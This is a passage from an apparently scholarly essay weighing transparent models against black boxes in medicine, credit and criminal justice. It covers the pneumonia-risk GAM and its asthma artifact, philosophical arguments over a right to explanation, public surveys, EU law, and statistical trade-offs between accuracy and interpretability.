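Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with newer methods. It covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and records 46 facts about each patient, from age and heart rate to signs on a chest x-ray. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred model was a GAM that also includes some pairs of inputs. The training procedure chose 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 parts, each of which a doctor can view as a curve or a heat map.

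| Model | AUC for death from pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted ensemble | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

The transparent models did slightly better than the modern black boxes. The table leaves out the old neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put its AUC at about 0.86, level with the best GAM. Logistic regression did worse partly because it couldn't handle continuous measurements, so medical experts had divided them into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave their model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. On this dataset, hospitals would have lost almost no accuracy by using a transparent model once researchers had invented the right kind. In the 1990s the project had to choose between the neural network and logistic regression, and it chose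 logistic regression, giving up some accuracy for safety.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its curve for asthma showed this. A doctor can set that curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other 55 parts. The model adds up the contributions of its inputs on a log-odds scale. A patient with a total of −2.2 has a 10% chance of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, which raises the total to −1.2 and the chance to 23%.

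The researchers found similar problems in the other curves. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably because patients with these conditions also received earlier or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds heart disease. The researchers believe the old neural network had learned these patterns too. They missed them in the 1990s because the rule-based system produced no rules about them. The curve for heart rate exposed a fault in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because whoever compiled the dataset had entered every normal heart rate as zero, leaving no values in that range.

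### Two readings of the case

For Caruana and colleagues, the case shows what people gain from reading a model. They found the asthma problem by reading one rule, before any hospital acted on the predictions. Testing the neural network on held-out patients wouldn't have revealed it. Those patients came from the same hospitals, where asthmatics also went to intensive care, so predicting a low risk for asthmatics was correct and raised the network's score. A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions might have revealed the problem, but only by putting asthmatic patients in danger.

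London reads the case as a mismatch between the data and the question. The records showed how many patients died after receiving the usual care, while the hospitals wanted to know how many would die if they were not admitted. For patients with characteristics $x$, the data give

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(\text{death} \mid x, t)\, P(t \mid x)$$

where $t$ is the treatment and $P(t \mid x)$ is how often such patients receive it. To make up some figures, suppose 90% of asthmatics go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the other 10% get ordinary treatment, where 30% die. Their overall death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If 11% of other patients die, asthma looks protective, although an asthmatic without intensive care faces a risk of 30%.

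On this reading the neural network made no error about asthma. It correctly predicted how patients do under current practice, and a hospital could have used it to find those who do badly and may need more care. Treatment affects the apparent risk of every patient, because doctors treat people differently according to age, blood pressure and everything else in the records, so redrawing one curve doesn't remove the problem. The data also don't show where the new curve should go, so the correction depends on medical opinion, which London thinks is often wrong. He would add the treatments to the data. Even a simple model would then learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

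London is right about the cause of the problem, and the other side largely agrees. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, and Caruana (2017) lists as one of the project's lessons that using data for a purpose they were not designed for will always be risky. But London's diagnosis was easier to make after someone had seen the rule. The project's researchers had chosen the data and the question themselves, yet they recognised the mismatch only when a readable model produced an absurd result, which made the problem easy to spot.

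Reading a model is an unreliable way to catch errors, though, because the reader notices only patterns that look wrong. If the records had made a harmless condition look somewhat dangerous, a doctor might have accepted it. The old rule-based system gave no warning about chest pain. In the newer model the risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues can't say whether the jumps come from retirement, from doctors treating very old patients differently or from chance. A model can also be too large to check. They built the same kind of model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it was practically as accurate as a boosted ensemble, with an AUC of 0.783. But it has more than 4,000 parts, and nobody is going to inspect them all for absurd results.

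### Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard than people

London's remark that a doctor's judgement is a black box raises the question of whether people and machines are held to the same standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand more openness from algorithms than any human decision-maker could provide. A judge or loan officer can give reasons, but these don't reveal the mental process behind the decision, and people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. They quote an observer who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a smartly dressed young applicant than for an unshaven one. They also cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges about as much as jurors. Appeals expose little of this, because higher courts seldom overturn a trial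 judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth.

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of explaining behaviour. When Mary stays at home on Saturday, we can say that she wants to save money for a house and believes she spent too much last week. Dennett calls this an explanation from the intentional stance, which uses only beliefs and desires. An explanation from the design stance would describe how the parts of her brain work together, and nobody asks her for one. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should resemble the first kind. A car insurer could tell a customer which facts counted most in setting the price, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They support some right to an explanation, but they don't think it should require revealing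 the model's inner workings.

Zerilli and colleagues mainly criticize a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee said that regulators in fields such as medicine and law must be able to require more transparent AI, even if it is less powerful and less accurate. They object that this could keep the best models out of the fields that would gain most from them, and leave decisions to people whose reasoning is no easier to inspect. For high-stakes decisions such as parole or medical screening, they recommend certification and regular performance checks, whether a person or a machine decides. This is close to London's proposal.

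Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this double standard arises because people wrongly believe they understand human decisions, and so worry less about them. If so, people's feeling that a doctor is easier to understand than a neural network is poor evidence that the doctor really is.

Even if algorithms are as transparent as human decision-makers, they may still not be transparent enough. *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, divides the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues into two premises. The first is that black-box AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. If judges are unavoidably hard to inspect, that is a regrettable limit on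 courts, but a poor reason to accept the same limit in a machine that its makers could build differently.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend asking more of algorithms than of people. They start with the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the plane's stability system a wrong reading of its angle, and the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description is accurate but useless for preventing the next crash. For that, engineers need to know that the design relied on a single sensor. They can examine such a design and change it, whereas nobody can yet explain most human decisions from the wiring of the brain, let alone rewire it. The paper argues that this control makes people more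 responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, so algorithms should by default meet a higher standard.

They also doubt that explanations in terms of beliefs and reasons are always available. Take a network that decides whether a picture contains a dog from 1,200 numbers describing the colours of its pixels. One of the quantities it relies on might be

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

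which corresponds to nothing a person would call a reason, such as "dogs have four legs". Günther and Kasirzadeh share Rudin's worry that a post-hoc explanation may not match what the network computes. For a model like this, the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues consider sufficient may not exist.

The Boeing example supports open designs better than it supports simple ones. Engineers could follow the stability system's logic, and investigators traced the fault once they examined it. Publishing every weight of a neural network would satisfy a demand for an open design without making the network readable. Günther and Kasirzadeh also concede that their default can give way, for example if it would keep a powerful but opaque algorithm out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough. Zerilli and colleagues concede, in the other direction, that they would probably accept stricter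 rules for AI once it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Both sides therefore want as much transparency as they can get with little sacrifice, and neither says how many correct diagnoses it would give up for more.

### How accuracy reaches the patient

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, answer London by his own standard, the health of patients. They accept that a less accurate model carries risks, but argue that a prediction does not improve a patient's health by itself. A doctor has to notice it, believe it, work out what it means for this patient and choose a treatment, and the patient has to agree. A more accurate model can therefore do less good than a less accurate one if doctors ignore or misread it.

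Some doctors may ignore a black box's advice. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. It is most common among people who have expertise in the task, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. All three conditions could apply to a specialist using a diagnostic neural network.

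A small calculation shows when aversion matters more than accuracy. Let $D$ be how often a doctor is right without help, $A$ how often the model is right and $u$ the share of cases in which the doctor adopts its output. If these cases are no different from the rest, the doctor's final accuracy is

$$uA + (1-u)D = D + u(A - D).$$

Suppose a doctor alone is right 80% of the time, a black box 92% and a transparent model 89%. If the doctor adopts the black box's output in half of cases, she will be right 86% of the time. If she adopts the transparent model's output in 80% of cases, she will be right 87.2% of the time, although that model is three points less accurate. These figures are invented, and different ones could favour the black box. If she adopted its output in 65% of cases, she would be right 87.8% of the time.

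Doctors also differ in what they want from a model. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some pathologists expected an AI to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One pathologist in the second group said the AI didn't have to be very accurate, since a pathologist would look at those areas anyway. For such a user, knowing why the model marked an area may be worth more than a small gain in accuracy.

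Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a preference for accurate black boxes can itself be a "lethal prejudice". They don't reject black boxes altogether, and think they could bring large benefits to medicine. They also mention Rudin's view that accuracy and transparency often don't really conflict, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that even if doctors' preference for readable models is mere prejudice, developers have reason to respect it, because an unused model helps no one. This argument is weaker where it treats the preference as fixed. Doctors might come to trust a black box after training, or after a few years of good results, as they came to trust MRI. Patients' preferences may also differ from doctors'. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who discuss a policy question, were less inclined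 to put explanations above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

Greater use of a model isn't always an improvement either. A doctor who finds a model easy to understand may also accept its advice when it is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates trust that the advice doesn't deserve. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, explanations can raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. The important question is whether doctors accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, which the experiments on users test more directly than a philosophical argument can.

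The reply also assumes that a doctor decides how to use the model's output. Hinton's AI surgeon operates by itself, so its cure rate already measures what happens to patients. The same is true of software that makes a diagnosis without a specialist reviewing it. In these cases, higher accuracy in tests leads more directly to better health, and London's argument is much stronger.

### A trial that could decide between them

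Where a doctor does make the final decision, London and his critics have a factual disagreement about whether patients are sometimes better off overall with the less accurate model. Hatherley and colleagues claim that they are, and London allows a hospital to choose that model if so. Both also hold that accuracy on stored data can't prove a benefit to patients. A randomised trial would settle the disagreement by giving some doctors a black box and others a less accurate transparent model, then comparing their patients' health.

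*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) describes a setting that would suit such a trial. Hospitals use a points score, the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, to identify patients who are likely to fall. The researchers built an improved score that staff can still read and check, and compared it with XGBoost, a boosted ensemble. XGBoost predicted better, but the researchers favoured the readable score because it fits existing routines and they expect staff to trust it. London would ask for proof that this trust prevents more falls than the lost accuracy causes.

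In a trial, researchers could assign some hospitals to the existing score, some to the improved score and some to XGBoost, then count injuries from falls. They should assign whole hospitals rather than individual patients, because a nurse who had studied the readable score would still use what she had learned from it when working with XGBoost. A fourth group of hospitals could receive the improved score's outputs without seeing how it works. If that group had more injuries than the hospitals where staff could see how the score works, the difference would come from seeing the model's logic. The researchers would also need to report results for different kinds of patients, which is what Crawford asked about Hinton's surgeon.

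Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of patients die under one model and 11% under the other, detecting the difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 14,700 patients in each group. Assigning whole hospitals rather than individual patients raises this number, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results. Developers can test a model's accuracy on stored records in an afternoon, which helps explain why they do this far more often.

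*Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) proposes trials with a "centaur" group, in which a clinician and a transparent model choose the embryo together. It says this is not yet possible with a black box, because the clinician can only accept or reject the whole recommendation. But a clinician can also weigh a black box's output against what she sees in the embryo.

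*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports a recent experiment in which 30 pharmacists checked medications, 15 with advice from a black box and 15 with advice from an AI that also showed how uncertain it was. The black box slowed the pharmacists down, and its bad advice made them less accurate. Those who saw the uncertainty generally decided faster and were better protected when the AI wrongly told them to approve a medication. This supports Hatherley and colleagues' premise that the same kind of advice can help or harm depending on what the user sees with it. But a measure of uncertainty doesn't reveal a model's logic, and the experiment measured pharmacists' decisions rather than patients' health. It also didn't test whether transparency can make up for lower accuracy.

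## Whether transparency is good in itself

A patient, a defendant or a loan applicant may have a claim to see how a model judged them, even if seeing it changes no outcome. A trial that counts injuries or deaths would not measure this benefit.

Philosophers call something intrinsically valuable if it is good for its own sake, as happiness is, and instrumentally valuable if it is good because of what it leads to, as money is. Transparency might have intrinsic value, in which case a world with readable models would be better than an otherwise identical world without them. It might have only instrumental value, for example because it helps engineers find errors. Or it might be part of treating people fairly, as a hearing is part of a fair trial. A court wrongs a guilty man if it convicts him without a hearing, even if a hearing would have led to the same verdict.

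Suppose Bank A uses a rule list to refuse loans to anyone whose debts exceed 40% of yearly income or who missed two payments in the past year. Bank B uses a neural network that nobody can follow but that gives the same answer as the rule list for every possible applicant. The banks lend to the same people and lose the same amount of money. Their customers also behave alike, so nobody at Bank A uses the rules to plan or to appeal. Both banks refuse Maria, whose debts are 45% of her income. If transparency has only instrumental value, she is no worse off at Bank B. Anyone who thinks she is worse off has to explain what she lacks there.

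### The value of knowing

She might lack knowledge, which many philosophers consider good in itself. One account builds on W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, who thought that people have several basic duties, such as telling the truth, keeping promises and helping others. Each counts in favour of an action, but another duty can outweigh it. According to this account, these duties imply a duty to make algorithms knowable, because sharing knowledge helps people, withholding it can be unjust, and citizens expect openness from those who hold power over them. The account defends a moral duty of transparency but treats transparency's value as instrumental, because transparency is only the condition that lets people acquire the knowledge.

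The duty has exceptions. The police may refuse to tell a citizen what makes their number-plate cameras fail, because the answer would help fleeing criminals and the refusal does the citizen no harm. A defendant who asks which facts went into a risk score has a much stronger claim, since an unfair prison sentence may depend on the answer. If full publication would do harm, an expert agency could inspect the algorithm and report to the public. But those who hold this view think nobody should use a system that can do serious harm if nobody can explain its decisions.

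In the case of the two banks, Maria does lose something on this account, because she doesn't know why Bank B refused her. But she would know just as little at Bank A if she never read the rules, so the loss comes from her lack of knowledge rather than the form of the model. The loss also seems very small. Knowing a bank's debt limit is of little value to someone who won't use it, and few people would accept even one more missed cancer to give patients this kind of knowledge.

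Most writers on the subject therefore defend transparency as a means to other goals. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medicine a problem insofar as it might keep a model from working well on new patients or keep doctors from making good decisions with it. A trial could measure both outcomes, but it would be less suited to measuring autonomy and procedural fairness, which Fazelpour also lists among the goals of interpretability.

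### The right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to stand up for themselves. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the state arrests and eventually executes Josef K. without telling him the charge or the rules of the court. Her real-life example is IMPACT, a complex and secret model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. The city fired teachers partly because of their ratings, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics there, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

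Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy". It includes being able to plan under a set of rules, for example by paying off debts before applying for a loan. It also includes being able to contest a mistaken or unfair decision and have a say in the rules. These abilities matter most where people can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a court, a welfare office or the credit system.

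For an interest to create a right, Vredenburgh requires that it be weighty, widespread and under threat, and that explanations protect it better than the alternatives would, without too great a burden. One alternative is to give people evidence of unfair treatment without an explanation. Against this, she cites the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and would need to know why the employer thought the test relevant before they could see that the reason was a bad one.

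On this view, Maria lacks the ability at Bank B to find out how to qualify next year or to check whether the bank has made a mistake. In the example she would not have used this ability, but that doesn't make it worthless. A citizen who never votes would still have a complaint if the state took away her vote. This is a better reason than the value of knowledge for thinking that transparency is part of fair treatment.

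But Maria needs an explanation, and Bank B could give her one without changing its model. It could publish Bank A's two rules as a description of its network, which would never mislead her because the two models never disagree. Vredenburgh accepts that an institution may decide with a complex algorithm and explain its decisions with simpler rules that are approximately true, along with the reasons for those rules. She also proposes free experts to help people use the explanations, as caseworkers help people who claim welfare.

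Knowing an algorithm's general rules can be enough to expose an error. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when they were out of work and rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicized this method, people could challenge false debts without learning how the algorithm had handled their own case.

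Real explanations seldom match a black box as well as Bank A's rules match Bank B's network. Rudin's objection applies here, since a defendant can't tell whether the simpler rules get his case wrong. Vredenburgh's answer depends partly on the stakes. If a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. For important benefits such as jobs, she would accept more abstract explanations, as long as all applicants can understand about equally well what the employer wants. Her argument therefore supports banning some black boxes in criminal justice, but not black boxes in general.

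Seth Lazar, another philosopher, makes a similar demand based on political theory. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, he argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, which opaque systems might make impossible. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) disagree. In *No right to an explanation*, they distinguish several versions of the right, including a right to have a particular official decision explained, and argue that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

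Other critics point out that an explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is true and they can check it, and that requiring such explanations can make decisions worse. For example, a university looking for an original researcher can't fully say in advance what originality will look like. If it has to give every candidate reasons that an outsider can verify, it may resort to counting publications and hire the wrong person. This objection is weaker for loans and bail, because the outcome the model predicts is defined in advance.

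### Justification instead of transparency

Some philosophers think people need to know why a decision is correct, and that learning how a model reached it is a poor way to find out. They imagine Dave, a patient with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would cause mouth sores and take away his appetite, and he comes from a community in which shared meals are central to life. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy. An AI recommends palliative care, which would relieve his symptoms without treating the cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. If the doctor could read the model, she would learn that ethnicity had influenced the advice and might reject it as prejudiced. It would help her instead to know that the advice is right because chemotherapy would destroy what Dave values most.

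These philosophers propose pairing the black box with a second model that would write a justification for each recommendation. The justification need not describe how the black box reached its answer. If the recommendation is wrong, they expect the justification to contain a factual error or a bad inference that an expert could notice. They admit that people may believe a justification that is plausible but false.

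The same philosophers discuss how reasonable-sounding justifications can hide discrimination. Suppose a bank's black box refuses Sam, a black applicant with a credit score of 680, and the second model's justification is that the bank requires 720. White applicants in a similar position need only 660. Either limit would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who reads one justification at a time will notice nothing wrong. The philosophers propose regular audits that compare the justifications given to similar applicants. The bank would need audits even with a transparent model, because a model that doesn't use race as an input can still use a postcode that indicates it.

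Audits are necessary, but this example shows why a readable model is also useful. If a rule list contained two different limits, anyone who read it would see them. An auditor can detect them only from applicants who score between 660 and 720. If the bank gets 200 black applicants a year and 5% of them score in that range, the auditor has ten cases a year to work with. Sam has no cases to compare, because he doesn't see other people's files.

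The argument is more convincing as a criticism of what transparency leaves out. Maria can see from Bank A's rules that her debts are too high, but not why the limit is 40% rather than 50%. If customers above 40% defaulted three times as often as those below, Bank B could tell her so, and this might be more useful to her than the rule alone. Vredenburgh agrees that people need the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. But if a justification has nothing to do with how the bank decides, Maria cannot rely on it to plan, because meeting the stated standard may not get her the loan.

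*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises an article in which Maya Krishnan makes a more general case against interpretability. She agrees with Lipton that the word is vague, and adds that interpretability is only a means to ends that people can often reach more directly. For example, someone worried about discrimination can compare a model's error rates for different groups, as ProPublica did with COMPAS without seeing its formula.

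Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, suggests another substitute. If nobody can understand how a system works, people should at least be able to challenge its decisions. He mentions a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on the CVs of past applicants, most of whom were men. The tool learned to mark down CVs containing words associated with women, and Amazon scrapped it after people noticed. But a right to challenge a decision is worth less to someone who doesn't know what to challenge. Glenn Rodríguez could point to a wrong entry on his COMPAS form but couldn't show that it had affected his score. An appeal could help someone like him even if the formula isn't published, provided the appeal body can correct the entry and rerun the model.

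### Transparency as manipulation

The philosopher Wang argued in 2022 that publishing an accurate account of a model can wrong people, which would mean that transparency is not always good. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, reconstructs the argument, which concerns the FICO score that more than 90% of American lenders use to judge borrowers. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score, so people learn that paying bills on time will raise it. They start paying on time, and gradually come to see the standard as natural and the score as objective. Wang thinks they then stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders gain customers who can pay high interest and seldom default. Wang concludes that openness about the score manipulates people by exploiting their weaknesses.

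Klenk thinks Wang is right to worry but relies on a mistaken idea of manipulation. Following social norms is an ordinary human trait, and calling it a weakness would make most of social life look like exploitation. Exploiting a weakness is also not the same as manipulating someone. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits the employee's position without manipulating the employee. If the information about FICO is accurate, any injustice lies in the scoring system, which would still exist if the company disclosed nothing about it.

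According to Klenk, a person or company manipulates people if it chooses a way of influencing them because it works, and not because it will show them reasons. Suppose a company explains its algorithm in a video instead of a text. It is manipulating its customers if it chose the video to make itself look good, but not if it chose the video because they would understand the algorithm better. On this view, even a clear and accurate explanation can be manipulative if the company chose it only for publicity and its helpfulness was an accident.

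That conclusion stretches the usual meaning of the word. Regulators also can't easily find out why a company chose a video, but they can more easily test whether customers understand and can use the explanation. Klenk notes, too, that whether disclosure makes people less critical of a system is an open empirical question. Still, both philosophers give reasons to doubt that openness is good regardless of its purpose and effects. If Bank A published its rules to make an unfair debt limit seem natural, their being public would be a poor defence.

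### What the public wants

Surveys show that people care about explanations, but usually less than about accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5, the top of the scale, for reviewing parole and 2 for sorting photographs. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person.

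In two further studies, representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave explanations average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. People rated explanations about one and a half points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. In an experiment with five uses, including allocating vaccines and hiring, explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high and when the vaccines or jobs were scarce. Another 261 people rated models with accuracies from 60% to 90%, and their desire for explanations fell only slightly as accuracy rose.

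The results changed when people had to choose between accuracy and explainability. Nussberger and colleagues gave 112 people a slider that ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable AI to a completely explainable but wholly inaccurate one, then repeated the study with a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. Both groups favoured accuracy on average, slightly more when stakes were high. The preference was modest, at about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly four in ten people would have favoured explainability. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of accuracy included the word "mistakes", which may have made accuracy sound more important.

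The slider doesn't resemble any choice a hospital faces, because nobody would use a wholly inaccurate model. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes a more realistic exercise. In February 2019, 36 people formed two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. They spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI, then voted for one of three systems in each case. The most accurate system outperformed human experts but gave no explanation, while the least accurate performed worse than the experts but gave a full explanation.

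| Use | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The stakes can't explain this pattern, since a stroke is at least as serious as a criminal charge. The jurors' reasons fit Vredenburgh's account better. They valued explanations that would help people learn and improve their prospects, or help someone find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation this way, but a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment. One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. But there were only 36 jurors, and the two juries disagreed about job applicants.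 The Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one.

None of these studies asked about a case like the two banks, where the models differ only in whether someone can read them. People who want explanations from an accurate AI may value transparency for its own sake, or they may expect an explainable AI to be fairer or easier to correct. In the second case, their preference depends on a factual belief that could be false.

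Even a clear preference would not settle what is right. If 33 of 36 people would give up explanations for better kidney matching, the other three may still have a right to an explanation, because a majority can't waive someone else's right. Likewise, a majority that likes explanations has no obvious authority to impose a less accurate diagnosis on patients who would die as a result. Preferences matter more when people choose for themselves. A patient who understands both options and picks the opaque one has a strong claim to get it, whatever the public thinks.

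### What the law requires

American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The GDPR's preamble mentions such a right, but van der Veer and colleagues point out that the preamble isn't binding and that lawmakers removed the right from the binding articles.

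The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the scoring company had applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

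The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty to explain certain decisions made using systems it classes as high-risk, including many that score people for credit or assist judges. If an organisation uses such a system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the start date of the explanation duty unchanged, but the duty depends on that definition, so it is unclear what force it would have before the definition applies.

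Neither the ruling nor the explanation duty in the AI Act requires a transparent model. Bank B could keep its neural network if it told Maria truthfully that her debts were too high and that she would have got the loan with debts below 40% of her income. An invented justification would not satisfy the court, because it would not describe the procedure the bank had applied. Bank A could comply more easily by sending Maria the rule she failed. But a transparent model doesn't guarantee compliance. A bank that sent her all the curves of a GAM with 4,000 parts would be giving her the kind of complex formula the court considers insufficient.

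## When theory predicts a cost in accuracy

Bank A lost no accuracy by using a rule list, because its rules were assumed to always agree with Bank B's network. A real bank doesn't know in advance whether a readable model will predict as well as a black box. It can use statistical theory to understand when to expect a readable model to predict worse or better, but not to work out how large the difference will be.

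### How a limit on models changes the error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat transparency as a limit on which models a training program may choose. They don't define transparency. They assume only that someone can sort the models on offer, $\mathcal{H}$, into readable and unreadable ones. A hospital might count a decision tree as readable if it has at most ten leaves. The program then picks the model with the fewest errors on the training data, either from all the models or only from the readable ones. On new cases, the model it picks, $\hat{h}$, has the error

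$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the error of the best model available. Excluding unreadable models can raise this error, and Fazelpour defines the predictive cost as that rise. The estimation error arises because the program learns from only a sample of cases, so it may pick a model that fits chance patterns in that sample. A larger collection contains more models that fit by luck, so excluding some models tends to reduce the estimation error. Excluding unreadable models makes predictions worse overall if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls, and better if it rises by less.

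Suppose the best black box is wrong about 10% of patients and the best readable model about 12%. After training on 1,000 patients, estimation error adds six percentage points for the black box and two for the readable model. If these additions shrink with the square root of the number of training cases, the totals are:

| Training cases | Error of black box | Error of readable model |
|---|---|---|
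| 1,000 | 16% | 14% |
| 4,000 | 13% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 10.6% | 12.2% |

With these invented figures, a small clinic would predict better with the readable model, while a national health service would predict worse.

The square root comes from a standard upper limit on the estimation error, which is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $m$ is the number of training cases, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the models can divide into yes and no in every possible way. Readable models can't have a larger $d$ than the full collection that contains them. But a lower ceiling doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the formula shows how a readable model could win without proving that it will.

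A readable model can also be harder to find. Suppose the right rule flags a patient who has fever and confusion, or low oxygen and a fast pulse, or chest pain and a history of heart disease. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no fast program can reliably find accurate rules of this form as the number of inputs grows, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A fast program can succeed if it is allowed to give its answer as a list of conditions that must all hold, each made of three facts joined by "or". With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are up to 64,000 such conditions, so the list can be too long to read. In this example the best readable model is as accurate as any other, but the hospital may be unable to find it. This is a worst case, and real problems can be much easier, as the speed of CORELS in Broward County showed.

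Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that their account is simplified. They assume that a model is either readable or not, that this is the same for everyone, and that the judgement is independent of the training data. In practice, a doctor may be able to follow a model that a patient can't, and a team often decides whether a model is readable only after training it.

### A price on each rule

Instead of setting a fixed limit, a training program can charge for size. CORELS, for example, minimises the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule, while *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) charges for each leaf. The penalty acts as an exchange rate between size and errors: at $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule costs as much as errors on 1% of the training cases. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) converts the rate into a number of cases by multiplying $\lambda$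 by the size of the training set and rounding up. In each of the ten rounds on the Broward County data, CORELS trained on about 6,216 people. Angelino and colleagues show how the lists grew as the price fell:

| $\lambda$ | Predictions that one more rule must correct | Rules in the best list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 125 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 2 or 3 |
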